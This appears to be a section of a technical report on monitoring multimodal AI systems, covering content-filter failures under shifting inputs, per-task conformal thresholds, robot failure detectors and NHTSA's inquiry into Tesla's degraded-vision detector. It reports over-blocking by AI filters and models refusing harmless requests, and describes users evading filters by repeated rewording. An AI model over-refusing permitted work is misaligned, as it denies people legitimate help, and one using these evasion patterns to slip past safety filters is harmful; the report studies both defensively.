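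Meme filters can decline even more when the memes change. Saha and colleagues tested ProCap, a detector trained on memes about COVID-19. Its macro-F1 was 80.8% on similar memes, 49.8% on political ones and 47.3% on Kiela and colleagues' collection, where guessing would give about 50%. Real memes often refer to the same people and events, so a detector can do well by learning those references without learning how picture and text combine. Saha and colleagues also rewarded models during training for identifying the evidence in both picture and text, and for explaining how they combine. This improved results on unfamiliar datasets in 81% of comparisons, but by only 2.5 points on average.

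### Other languages and sounds

NVIDIA's guard holds up fairly well across languages. On one set of user prompts, its F1 ranged from 78% in Thai to 85% in English across the 12 languages in its training data. On another, it scored 71% in English and 72% in both Vietnamese and Russian, which its safety training did not include. The underlying model scored 68 to 69% in Vietnamese and Russian before the safety training, so much of this ability probably came from its general training. These tests used only text, so they do not measure how well the guard judges a picture with a Thai caption.

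A filter trained only on English labels varied much more across languages. In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) trained a small text filter this way and tested it in 17 languages. Its F1 was 86% in English and 56% in Hindi. They emphasize that the training helped in every language, including Hindi, where the untrained model scored 42%. An operator in India would probably care more about the 56% score than about the improvement.

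That text filter is also half of an audio filter. It checks a transcript, while a second classifier checks the recording for particular voices and for sounds such as gunfire or screams. A rule can require both to detect something, for example misinformation in the transcript and a public figure's voice. Such rules handle combinations that a designer anticipated, but a filter has to interpret the skunk meme without one.

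AudioGuard correctly identified both the type of voice and the type of content in 83% of spoken clips from Kang and colleagues' own benchmark, compared with 36% for Google's Gemini 3. Almost all of this gap came from identifying voices. Both systems judged the content correctly about 93% of the time, but the test also required them to name celebrities, and AudioGuard's voice classifier has labels for more than 6,000 of them. On four outside benchmarks, AudioGuard's lead was between 1 and 6 points. Background noise lowered its accuracy on the spoken clips from 83% to 79%.

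A filter may also fail on speech because it recognized the words incorrectly. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) separates recognition errors from safety failures in models that answer spoken requests. It presents the same unsafe request as text and as speech, and checks that the model understood the recording before scoring its response. The same design would work for filters.

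### When the policy changes

A photograph of a naked body may be acceptable in a medical course and unacceptable in an app for children. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether filters adjust to such differences. It combines seven risk categories with settings such as medical education, journalism and strict family protection to produce 28 policies. Its 2,000 test cases use 265 images, and nearly every image is allowed in some cases and prohibited in others.

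The main score is based on pairs of cases that share an image but have different correct verdicts. A filter gets credit only if both its verdicts are right, so random guessing would score about 25%. Six dedicated guard models scored between 1.6% and 10.5%, worse than chance, because they usually gave an image the same verdict whatever the policy allowed. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 45.5% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6%.

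Song and colleagues then trained their own guard on pairs of this kind. Training penalizes the guard unless it gives an image a higher "unsafe" score, by a set margin, under the policy that prohibits the image than under the policy that allows it. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 72.1%. Training on the same examples without the penalty reduced the average F1 from 77% to 59%.

The guard was still less accurate under unfamiliar policies. Its F1 was 86.8% for the kinds of policy in its training data and 67.0% for new kinds, and the F1 of a smaller version fell from 85.6% to 47.8%. An operator who writes a new policy therefore needs to test the guard on cases where the old and new policies require different decisions, because results under the old policy are a poor guide to how the guard will handle those cases.

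### Users who adapt to the filter

The shifts described so far would happen even without a filter. But some users change what they send because the filter blocked them, so the filter's errors influence which inputs become common.

A fixed test set overstates performance against such users. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the harmful requests in a test set. If a user makes ten different attempts and each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. The user can then repeat that request or share it with others. The filter may catch almost no requests of that kind, while its score on the test set is still 95%. A threshold set by conformal prediction does not protect against this either, because these requests are not exchangeable with the calibration cases.

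*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) criticizes most evaluations of toxicity classifiers for using fixed test data that leave out deliberately altered text. Kang and colleagues partly addressed this by keeping only harmful clips that standard transcript filters had not flagged. But they did not choose clips for their ability to get past AudioGuard, so its results may still overstate how well it works against users who adapt to it.

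Unintended changes in a filter's inputs can also make the filter easier to evade on purpose. Qu and colleagues found that most of the classifiers they tested were more vulnerable to deliberate changes in AI-generated images than in real ones.

Monitoring the whole stream of inputs may not reveal that users have adapted, because coded abuse can spread while the overall distribution of text changes only modestly (*DriftGuard*, 2026). *DriftGuard* therefore also tracks the parts of the stream where harmful content is likely and the cases that the classifier has probably missed, and updates the classifier with hard examples from both. To measure the detection rate, an operator would still need people to label a random sample of what the filter let through, and testers to keep trying to get past the current version.

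### Blocking too much

Filters also block content that they should allow. Singh and colleagues ran NVIDIA's guard on three collections of harmless images. It flagged 0.1% of school science diagrams, 3% of university exam questions and 6% of scanned documents, which can resemble private records. The guard's training data had included harmless documents to prevent such false alarms. Llama Guard 4, Meta's guard, flagged 1.5% of the documents but 6.1% of the exam questions, so a filter's average false-alarm rate may not apply to a particular operator's images.

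Over-blocking can be much worse when images look risky but the policy allows them, as with medical, artistic or news pictures. In Song and colleagues' test, the guard model GuardReasoner-VL-3B had an F1 of 63.6% and an accuracy of 52.1% on the familiar kinds of policy. If about half the cases should be blocked, as the other models' results suggest, these figures imply that it flagged about 84% of the prohibited cases and 79% of the permitted ones. As in the robot tests, a monitor can have a respectable F1 even when it is bad at distinguishing prohibited cases from permitted ones.

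Of two classifiers in Qu and colleagues' study, the one that missed fewer hateful images wrongly flagged more safe ones. On images in the hate category, Q16 missed 31% of the hateful images and flagged 17% of the safe ones, while GPT-4V missed 14% and flagged 43%.

Changing a model's instructions can have a similar effect. When Palaskar and colleagues told Gemini 1.5 to be helpful instead of harmless, its refusal rate fell from 62% to 10% for borderline requests, such as a picture of a chemistry textbook with the question "what could we create with these mixtures?" But its refusal rate for unsafe requests also fell, from 91% to 54%. The same change made Qwen2.5-VL-32B refuse more safe requests (23%, up from 13%) and fewer unsafe ones (58%, down from 71%).

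An operator can usually control the trade-off between false alarms and missed harmful content more precisely by adjusting a threshold. AudioGuard's average accuracy on Kang and colleagues' benchmark was 87% with thresholds of 0.5. It fell to 36% with thresholds of 0.1, probably because of false alarms, and to 40% with thresholds of 0.9, which missed too much. The best setting depends on how serious each kind of error is for the task and how rare harmful content is.

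If a filter gives a surgical photograph and a prohibited image the same score, any threshold will block both or allow both. The filter can tell them apart only if it also considers the context and applies a policy that exempts medical images.

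## Should monitors differ by type of task?

Monitors should differ when tasks fail in different ways or when their failures have different costs, but every separate threshold or monitor needs its own calibration data. Take an operator whose model writes photo captions, reads charts and answers questions about documents. There are four basic options:

| Option | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
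| One score and one threshold for all tasks | One calibration set | Some tasks get far more false alarms than others |
| One score, with a threshold for each task | A calibration set for each task | New and rare tasks have too few cases |
| A separate monitor for each task | A design or training data for each task, and a calibration set | It is expensive, and each request has to reach the right monitor |
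| Several monitors on every task | A threshold for each monitor | False alarms add up |

An operator can also mix them, for example by running two monitors on every task and giving each a different threshold per task.

### One threshold for two tasks

Suppose 90% of the model's correct answers are captions and 10% are chart readings. With a single threshold for both tasks, the monitor flags 2% of the correct captions and 32% of the correct chart readings. The overall false-alarm rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%, so the monitor seems to meet a 5% target, even though people who work with charts get a warning on almost a third of correct chart readings.

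If usage then changes so that half of the correct answers are chart readings, the overall rate rises to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 32% = 17%. Neither task has changed, and the monitor works as well on each as before, but an operator who tracks the number of alarms might conclude that the model had become worse. A conformal threshold has the same problem, because its guarantee applies to the mix of tasks in the calibration set.

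A monitor's false alarm rate can differ by type of task. For example, NVIDIA's content filter flagged harmless scanned documents far more often than harmless science diagrams.

Kim (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Are Fast Self-Checking Pointing Decision Models*, tested one conformal threshold on five benchmarks. The model receives an image and a phrase, such as an object's name, and marks a region that should contain the target in 90% of images. Kim set the threshold on 2,000 held-out examples. The region contained the target in 90.3% of all test images, but the figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 97.6% to 80.5% and was lowest on the two furthest from the training data. This threshold controls the size of a region, but the same arithmetic applies to a threshold that controls an alarm. If images like those in the worst benchmark became more common, the overall figure would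 drop even if the model stayed the same.

### A threshold for each group

Group-conditional calibration, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, avoids this by setting a separate threshold for each group. The operator defines the groups in advance, using only information that will be available when a new case arrives, and then sets each group's threshold from the scores of its successful calibration cases. With 199 correct captions, 19 correct chart readings and a 5% limit, the caption threshold is the tenth-highest caption score and the chart threshold is the highest chart score.

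Each group now has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, averaged over calibration sets. Any weighted average of these rates is also at most 5%, so the overall limit holds for any mix of tasks. The guarantee requires exchangeability only within each group, so it covers a rise in the number of charts but not a new style of chart.

*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test on a multimodal model. The robot model proposes several movements, a scoring function picks one, and BOKBO decides whether the robot should carry it out or hold still. A small network uses the camera images, the movement and the task to predict whether the movement would exceed a force limit. BOKBO is designed so that at most 5% of the movements the robot carries out are unsafe.

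They repeated the calibration on many random splits of the data from ten simulated tasks. With one threshold for all tasks, the 5% limit held in 94% of the splits for the tasks taken together, but in only 71% for ketchup, the worst task. With a separate threshold for each task, the worst task was milk, at 93%. The typical share of unsafe movements rose from 3.1% to 3.4%, so separate thresholds made the limit hold more often for the worst task but did not make the robot safer on average.

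These measurements are more convincing than the guarantee that comes with them. The rule limits the share of all decisions that are both executed and unsafe, but Singh and colleagues claim that it limits the share of executed movements that are unsafe. If the first share is 4% and the robot executes half of the movements, the second is 8%.

The same study shows that even the definition of a failure may have to differ by task. A single limit of 50 newtons would have classified 92% of expert demonstrations with butter as unsafe, and 22% of those with tomato sauce. The model exceeded that limit in 45% of its movements. The researchers then set each task's limit at 10 newtons above the 99th percentile of the experts' peak forces, with a minimum of 50, and the share of violations fell to 8.6%. The limit for butter became 260 newtons, while the other nine were between 50 and 99. This method assumes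 that the forces the experts used were safe, which someone would need to check before using such a limit around people or fragile objects.

Monitors can group cases by which inputs are present instead of by task. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) does this, with a separate threshold for each combination of inputs. On an artificial problem and three real benchmarks, every combination met its target, and the gap between complete and incomplete inputs was much smaller than with one threshold on the same model. This grouping is practical because there is no uncertainty about which inputs have arrived. However, the number of groups grows quickly as modalities are added. Four modalities have 15 possible combinations, so a 5% limit would need at least 285 calibration cases.

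Groups can also overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) adjusts a text model's confidence for groups based on topic, features of the written reasoning, or both.

Grouping cannot correct a shift within a group. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), four text models shared a threshold, and low scores from three of them had loosened it for the fourth. Separate thresholds removed that distortion. With a 5% error target, they also restored most of the coverage that two vulnerable models had lost, bringing it to about 90% and 88%. With a 10% target, the loss of coverage persisted because the models' behavior had changed.

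### Perception errors and reasoning errors

A separate threshold doesn't help if the score is uninformative for that task. For example, token entropy works fairly well on short answers about images but is close to guessing on long ones.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gives a reason to expect such differences between tasks. It tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

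An AI judge assigned these causes. A second judge agreed on 84% of the cases and put the share of perception errors at 72%. People checked only a sample. The researchers chose questions that had already made some model fail, and 58% of the questions include an image, so the share of perception errors in ordinary use could be quite different.

Extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. Kelly and colleagues scored models on sets of four similar questions, counting a set only if the model got all four right on each of four tries. When they reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision questions.

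If more reasoning hardly changes what a model gets from an image, a monitor that reads the reasoning will probably find few signs of a perception error, but it could catch some text errors. This is an inference, because Kelly and colleagues tested models, not monitors. In their analysis of text errors, models made mistakes in 132 cases while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of these, the model worked out the correct result but then wrote a different final answer, which a monitor could catch by comparing the reasoning with the answer. A model that miscounts the keys on a ring may leave no such contradiction, so a monitor would have to check the image.

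Repeated sampling would also detect some errors better than others. About half of the shortfall in the models' scores came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Disagreement between answers is a more dependable signal of error for questions with mixed results.

An operator can't tell which tasks are risky from how hard people find them. People were least accurate on mathematical questions (76%) and most accurate on vision questions (84%), while the models were more accurate on mathematical questions (98%) than on vision questions (83%). People and models answered different sets of questions, so only the order of their scores is comparable.

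Tasks and causes of error don't match one to one. A model can get a question about a chart wrong because it misjudges the height of a bar or because it reads two values correctly but subtracts them wrongly. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) therefore trains a model to report two confidence scores, one for what it sees and one for its reasoning. The training signal for visual confidence combines token entropy with how much the model's output changes when the image is altered. Across 13 benchmarks, using two scores made the model's confidence more accurate. A single monitor can use these scores to separate errors by cause, without anyone sorting requests by task.

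Studies of text models also favor narrow monitors. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends looking for specific, clearly defined errors instead of hallucination in general. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that detectors from one domain did worse than chance in some others, and concludes that a detector based on individual neurons needs new labels and new training in each domain. This supports using separate monitors, but it also means that each added domain requires more work.

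### Erratic robots and stalled robots

Robotics has the best evidence for matching monitors to kinds of failure. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, split robot failures into erratic behavior and lack of progress, and built a monitor for each.

STAC looks for erratic behavior by measuring disagreement between consecutive plans, which FailureSpot's rough labels also use. The plans overlap in time because the robot carries out only the first few movements of each one before making a new one. A robot that is in control may pass an obstacle on either side, but it shouldn't keep switching sides. At each step, STAC samples many possible plans, measures how much they differ from the previous step's samples where the two sets overlap, and adds the difference to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set using successful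 attempts.

STAC misses failures in which the robot's plans stay consistent, such as when it steadily puts an object in the wrong place. For these failures, a vision-language model uses the video so far, the task, the elapsed time and the time limit to assess whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which would be too slow for a collision but matters less for a robot that has stalled. When GPT-4o received only a single image instead of the video, it flagged every attempt, including the successful ones.

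In simulated tests where most failures were a lack of progress, STAC alone detected 44% of them. Adding the progress check raised detection to 93% and increased the false-alarm rate by 7%. Where the failures were erratic, STAC alone detected 99% of them with a false-alarm rate of 6%. Adding the progress check raised detection to 100% but also raised false alarms to 13%, so overall accuracy fell from 96% to 91%.

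On a real robot that pushed a chair, the pair detected all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful attempts. STAC's threshold in this test came from only 10 successful attempts, which can't support a false-alarm limit below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) applies a similar division to vision-language-action models, with signals that need less computation. One detector compares overlapping plans as STAC does, but uses only the plans that the robot makes anyway. It scales the difference by the robot's speed and smooths it over time. The other measures the Mahalanobis distance between the model's hidden state and the hidden states from its training data. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either detector's score exceeds its threshold. It needs no failed attempts for training and adds 1 to 3 milliseconds per plan.

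They tested it on six real tasks with two robot models. The plan detector did well when the robot made jerky movements. The hidden-state detector tended to do better when the robot retried the same action endlessly or fell back on a default movement. The table shows detection and false-alarm rates for one model, π₀.₅, on five of the tasks. The thresholds were meant to keep each detector's false-alarm rate at 5%.

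| Task | Plan detector | Hidden-state detector | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 82%, 14% | 3%, 0% | 82%, 14% |
| Drawer | 50%, 25% | 61%, 12% | 69%, 33% |
| Kitchen | 89%, 7% | 1%, 5% | 89%, 12% |
| Stacking | 35%, 0% | 53%, 0% | 66%, 0% |
| Mixer | 17%, 0% | 24%, 0% | 33%, 0% |

On the drawer, stacking and mixer tasks, the two detectors combined caught more failures than either did alone, so each caught some that the other missed on the same task. An operator who chose one detector per task would miss the failures that only the other one caught. Combining the detectors also limited the damage from a bad threshold. Each threshold was set from just 20 successful attempts, and Seligmann and colleagues warn that a single outlier among them can raise it a lot. That may be why the hidden-state detector found almost nothing on the blocks and kitchen tasks. The small calibration sets may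 also explain why false alarms on the drawer task were so far above the target.

Seligmann and colleagues emphasize that only the combination of the plan and hidden-state detectors ranks among the best three of six methods on nearly all tasks. But it has no clear advantage over the plan detector in average area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the precision of alarms over all detection rates and doesn't depend on a threshold. For π₀.₅, the plan detector averages 83% over the six tasks, the combination 77% and the hidden-state detector 72%. For the other model, X-VLA, the plan detector and the combination both average about 94%. The combination does have fewer very bad results at a fixed threshold, and it often raises the alarm earlier.

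Both detectors can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because its plans and hidden states look normal. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model to catch these cases, as Agia and colleagues do with their progress check.

### What separation costs

Every group needs at least 19 successful calibration cases for a 5% false-alarm limit and 99 for a 1% limit. Treating 20 tasks as separate groups therefore takes at least 1,980 successful cases at the 1% limit. Rare tasks take the longest to reach the minimum. If chart readings make up 10% of the correct answers, a random sample needs about 990 correct answers to include 99 correct chart readings.

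Calibrating on the minimum of 19 cases per group is also risky. With ten such groups, the chance that at least one has a true false-alarm rate above 10% is about 77%. Kim's results also varied widely when the threshold was set on ten labeled examples from the worst benchmark itself. The region contained the target in 90.8% of images on average, close to the aim, but in about one in ten draws of those examples the figure was below 80.7%, roughly as bad as with the shared threshold, or worse.

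A new task has no calibration cases. A score shared across tasks can still rank the new task's cases from the first day. SAFE, a single probe trained on many robot tasks, kept most of its accuracy on new tasks in simulation, but not on a real robot. The threshold remains a guess until the new task has produced enough successes to calibrate it.

An alternative to groups is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. Fuchs, Bary and Macq (2026) tried this in *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models*, using image classifiers that return a set of possible labels. Weighting by the ordinary similarity of image embeddings was no better than using a single threshold, but a modified similarity measure made the sets smaller while keeping the overall guarantee. They point out that a guarantee for every individual input is unattainable,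 so any guarantee must still average over cases in some way.

Each request also has to be assigned to a group. This is easy if the user presses a "read chart" button, but in a general chat assistant a classifier has to infer the task, and it may mislabel the same inputs that the model handles badly. The guarantee still holds as long as the classifier's pattern of errors doesn't change, because the calibration cases pass through the same classifier. The limit then applies to requests that the classifier labels as charts, whether or not they are charts.

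Task-specific thresholds can produce more false alarms when the task classifier's errors change. Suppose the monitor flags 5% of correct chart readings at the chart threshold and 40% at the caption threshold. Users then start sending photographs of printed charts, and the classifier labels half of all charts as ordinary photos, so the monitor applies the caption threshold to them. The false-alarm rate for charts rises to 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%, even if the model reads the new charts perfectly.

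Combining monitors can raise the false-alarm rate. If either of two monitors can raise the alarm and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate is between 5% and 10%, depending on how often they flag the same cases. On VLA-FAIL's kitchen task, two monitors with rates of 7% and 5% had a combined rate of 12%. The rate grows with every monitor added, as it does with repeated tests of a stream. Agia and colleagues mention this risk for their own pair of monitors.

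The operator can divide the error budget among the monitors, but each monitor then needs more calibration data. *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities* (2026) makes this point about prediction intervals, and the same arithmetic applies to alarms. If two monitors split a 5% budget equally, each gets 2.5% and needs at least 39 calibration cases. With five monitors, each gets 1% and needs at least 99.

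Calibrating the combination itself is often more efficient. The operator uses one set of successful cases to convert both scores to a common scale, such as each score's percentile in that set. They then record the higher of the two percentiles for each of 19 other successful cases and use the highest of these 19 numbers as the threshold. The combined false-alarm rate is then at most 5%, and because the calculation accounts for the actual overlap between the monitors, it doesn't waste any of the allowed false-alarm rate.

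### How to group tasks

The most defensible rule is to choose monitors based on how failures arise, set thresholds based on how serious the consequences would be, and separate tasks further only where the calibration data support it.

Robot studies provide direct evidence for using different monitors. Checks of plan consistency and checks of progress catch different failures, and no single detector in these studies was reliable for both kinds. For models that answer questions, the corresponding split is between checking the image and reading the reasoning. Support for this split is inferred from results on where models go wrong and how little extra reasoning helps them see, and from the argument that a monitor reading the reasoning would miss the same perception errors. A direct test would run both kinds of monitor on the same answers and count the perception errors and reasoning errors each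 catches.

Studies of simulated robot tasks, pointing at objects, and models with missing inputs provide good evidence that one threshold can hide very different error rates, and that separate thresholds help the worst-off group. None of these studies compares all four options on one system, so the best balance for a general assistant is a matter of judgment. An operator who keeps a shared threshold should at least report its false-alarm rate for each task, because an overall rate of 5% can hide a rate of 32% on one task.

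Using costs to set thresholds is an argument from decision theory, not an experimental result. If a score gives the true probability p that an answer is wrong, flagging the answer is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + M),

where F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed error. For photo captions the two costs might be equal, so the monitor should flag answers that are more likely wrong than right. If a chart shows drug doses and a missed error is 19 times as costly as a false alarm, the monitor should flag anything with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. The two tasks could share the same monitor and still need very different thresholds.

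Different tasks may need different false-alarm rates. Suppose a monitor detects 60% of errors and flags 5% of correct answers on both tasks, but 1% of captions and 30% of chart readings are wrong. In 1,000 captions, it raises about 6 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 11% of its alarms are correct, compared with 84% in 1,000 chart readings, where it raises 180 correct alarms and 35 false ones. People who check captions would soon learn to ignore the warnings, so a stricter threshold for captions may be worth the extra missed errors.

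Small tasks can share a threshold if they fail in the same way, have similar costs and score similarly on successful cases. A task that meets none of these conditions, or that is too new to judge, needs people to check its answers until it has its own calibration set.

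## What has happened where monitors are already in use?

The monitor in Tesla's cars, one of the best documented in everyday use, appears to have missed some of the conditions it was designed to detect. There is less public evidence from hospitals, where some radiology companies describe how they check their AI tools but give few figures on how many errors those checks catch.

### Tesla's detector for degraded vision

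Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with radar, but in mid-2021 the company began moving to cameras alone. It also built a monitor, the degradation detection system, which is meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. Tesla sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

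The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. When it closed the evaluation on March 18, 2026, it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

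NHTSA is still investigating these concerns and has not concluded in these documents that the cars have a defect. It opened an engineering analysis on the day the evaluation closed, in a second document with the same title. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and examines whether the detector falls short both in its original form and after a later update. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), an engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall.

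The analysis was still open in August 2026. NHTSA had sent Tesla 24 requests in July, with answers due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of them, including the request for crash-by-crash data, but not for the questions about the detector's error counts.

Tesla generally argues that the driver remains responsible. FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self driving tech*, which concerns a separate inquiry into FSD, reports that Tesla has told regulators and courts it repeatedly warns drivers that the system can't drive the car by itself. The owner's manuals include the same warning. Krisher (2024), in *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*, reports NHTSA's objection that Tesla's public statements conflict with these warnings.

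Tesla also says it has improved the cameras. On an April 2025 earnings call, it described a "direct photon-counting" technique that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If that is right, the technique would remove one cause of degradation, but not dust or fog.

### What the nine crashes leave open

Nine crashes can show that a monitor missed something, but not how often it does so, because they exclude any drive on which the detector noticed glare and warned the driver in time to prevent a crash. NHTSA requested the missing figures in its July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked for the detector's counts of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences, along with its thresholds and the miles Tesla's cars drove each month in each driving mode. It also asked how many of the cases Tesla used to train and test the detector showed fog, glare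 or dust.

By Tesla's own analysis, the updated detector might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. It would not necessarily have prevented those three, because an earlier warning helps only if the driver reacts. The updated detector could recognize a much larger share of all episodes of poor visibility than three in nine, because NHTSA was looking for crashes in which the detector had performed poorly. Still, Tesla's analysis suggests that the update would have made no difference in most of the crashes that prompted the inquiry.

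The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels kept it from consistently identifying such crashes, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting over part of the period. A company that searched for poor-visibility crashes by looking for its own detector's warnings would miss every crash in which the detector gave no warning. NHTSA's definition avoids this by also counting crashes where the poor visibility was identified through a later assessment or a customer's complaint.

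Information about failures can also arrive late. The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023, but Tesla did not submit its report until June 27, 2024, so a monitor that depends on labels would have lacked one of the most important ones for seven months. Tesla began developing the update to the detector the day after it submitted the report. The timing suggests that the report prompted the work, although NHTSA does not claim this. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting after the agency found numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes.

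### From detection to a driver's response

The robot studies counted an alarm as early if it came no later than the failure. A driver needs an earlier warning. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 31 meters a second. If the detector takes two seconds to recognize the glare and the driver takes two more to look up and brake, the car covers about 125 meters before it starts to slow down.

NHTSA therefore asks Tesla to break the delay into three stages: from when an obscured view first appears to when the system recognizes it, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to when FSD hands over control. These times are more useful than a single detection rate because each delay has a different remedy. A better detector would shorten the first delay, but a slow alert after quick recognition suggests a badly chosen threshold or a deliberate wait.

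The design of the alert matters too. In 2024 Tesla changed the color of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why, and whether anyone tested how the change affected drivers' ability to notice the alert and respond. Even if the detector is accurate, a driver who is looking at the road or a phone may miss a silent yellow message.

There can be good reasons to make an alert less sensitive. Drivers will learn to ignore one that goes off whenever the sun is low. The letter also includes a request for details of every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and of any rise in misses that followed. Without those figures, nobody outside Tesla can tell whether it chose a sensible balance between false detections and misses.

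A monitor that relies on a person to act is also less effective if that person believes they won't need to. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each one implies more capability than the system has.

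### When the shift also blinds the monitor

The Tesla case illustrates how a change that harms a model can also disable its monitor, which is a problem for many of the monitors described so far. FSD relies entirely on cameras to detect the road ahead. The detector's internal names, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", suggest that it also works from the camera images, though NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain its logic. If so, glare that hides a car from the driving system also removes some of the evidence that the detector needs. A white patch in the image could be glare, a white truck or bright sky.

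A related problem came up in NHTSA's separate inquiry into a feature for moving a Tesla by remote control. NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* reports that Tesla issued updates so that its software would miss fewer blocked cameras in wet and snowy conditions. NHTSA closed the inquiry because incidents were few and minor. Failing to detect a blocked camera can evidently have very different consequences in different uses.

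A second monitor helps less if it depends on the same images as the first. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of a model's failures. If their misses are independent, both miss the same failure only 1% of the time. But suppose a fifth of each monitor's misses come from a shared cause, such as glare. That cause alone makes both monitors miss 2% of failures. Each misses another 8% for unrelated reasons, and chance overlap between those misses adds about 0.65%. Both monitors therefore miss a little over 2.6% of failures, more than two and a half times the rate for independent monitors.

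Improving each monitor separately makes the shared cause matter more. If two monitors each miss only 1% of failures and a fifth of those misses still share a cause, both monitors miss about 0.21% of failures. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.01%, so the shared cause makes joint misses about 20 times as common.

Even these figures hold only if the mix of failures stays the same. If this kind of glare is present in 2% of failures during testing and 30% in a winter with low sun, both monitors will miss at least 30% of failures that winter. Each would still perform as before on the original test.

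The driver is FSD's last safeguard, but low sun and fog also make it harder for people to see, so the driver may be least able to help when the car most needs it. A person can lower a sun visor or slow down, but only after noticing that something is wrong.

Fixing the model's inputs can create a further problem for the monitor, because a threshold that suited the old images may not suit the new ones. NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted its thresholds when it introduced photon counting, which could change the images that reach the detector. The same question applies to any operator who installs a better camera or scanner, since the upgrade also shifts the distribution of the monitor's inputs.

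### A second sensor as a check

A monitor that uses a different sensor is less likely to fail for the same reason as the model. For cars, the obvious candidate is radar, which locates objects with radio waves, so it isn't affected by sun glare and works better than a camera in fog and dust. A car could drive using its cameras and use radar only to check them. If the radar detected a vehicle ahead and the camera system did not, the monitor would raise an alarm. This might help in cases like the additional crashes that NHTSA found, in which FSD had lost or never detected a vehicle in its path.

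Whether it would have helped in those crashes is unknown. During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to changes in the detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the test records and internal messages behind it. The document's contents are not public. Electrek, which is critical of Tesla, guesses from the title that they almost certainly show radar detecting things that cameras miss.

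Musk argues that radar makes the system less safe. In messages that Electrek published, he wrote that "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise". When two sensors disagree, the software has to choose which one to rely on, and it may choose an unreliable sensor over a correct one. He conceded that cameras combined with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed when Tesla made the change. Electrek replies that it is now widely available.

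The signal-to-noise argument is stronger against using radar to steer and brake than against using it to warn. A radar that only triggers warnings can't make the cameras' estimate worse, but it can still cause a lot of false alarms. Suppose the radar mistakes a road sign for a stopped vehicle once every 1,000 miles, and the cameras miss a vehicle once every 100,000 miles. Even if the radar catches every miss, drivers get 100 false warnings for each real one.

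Requiring several radar readings in a row before raising an alarm would reduce the false warnings, but it would also delay the real ones. Raising an alarm only if the camera images also show signs of glare would reduce false warnings too, but the alarm would again depend on the images that glare degrades, so glare could make both the cameras and the alarm fail.

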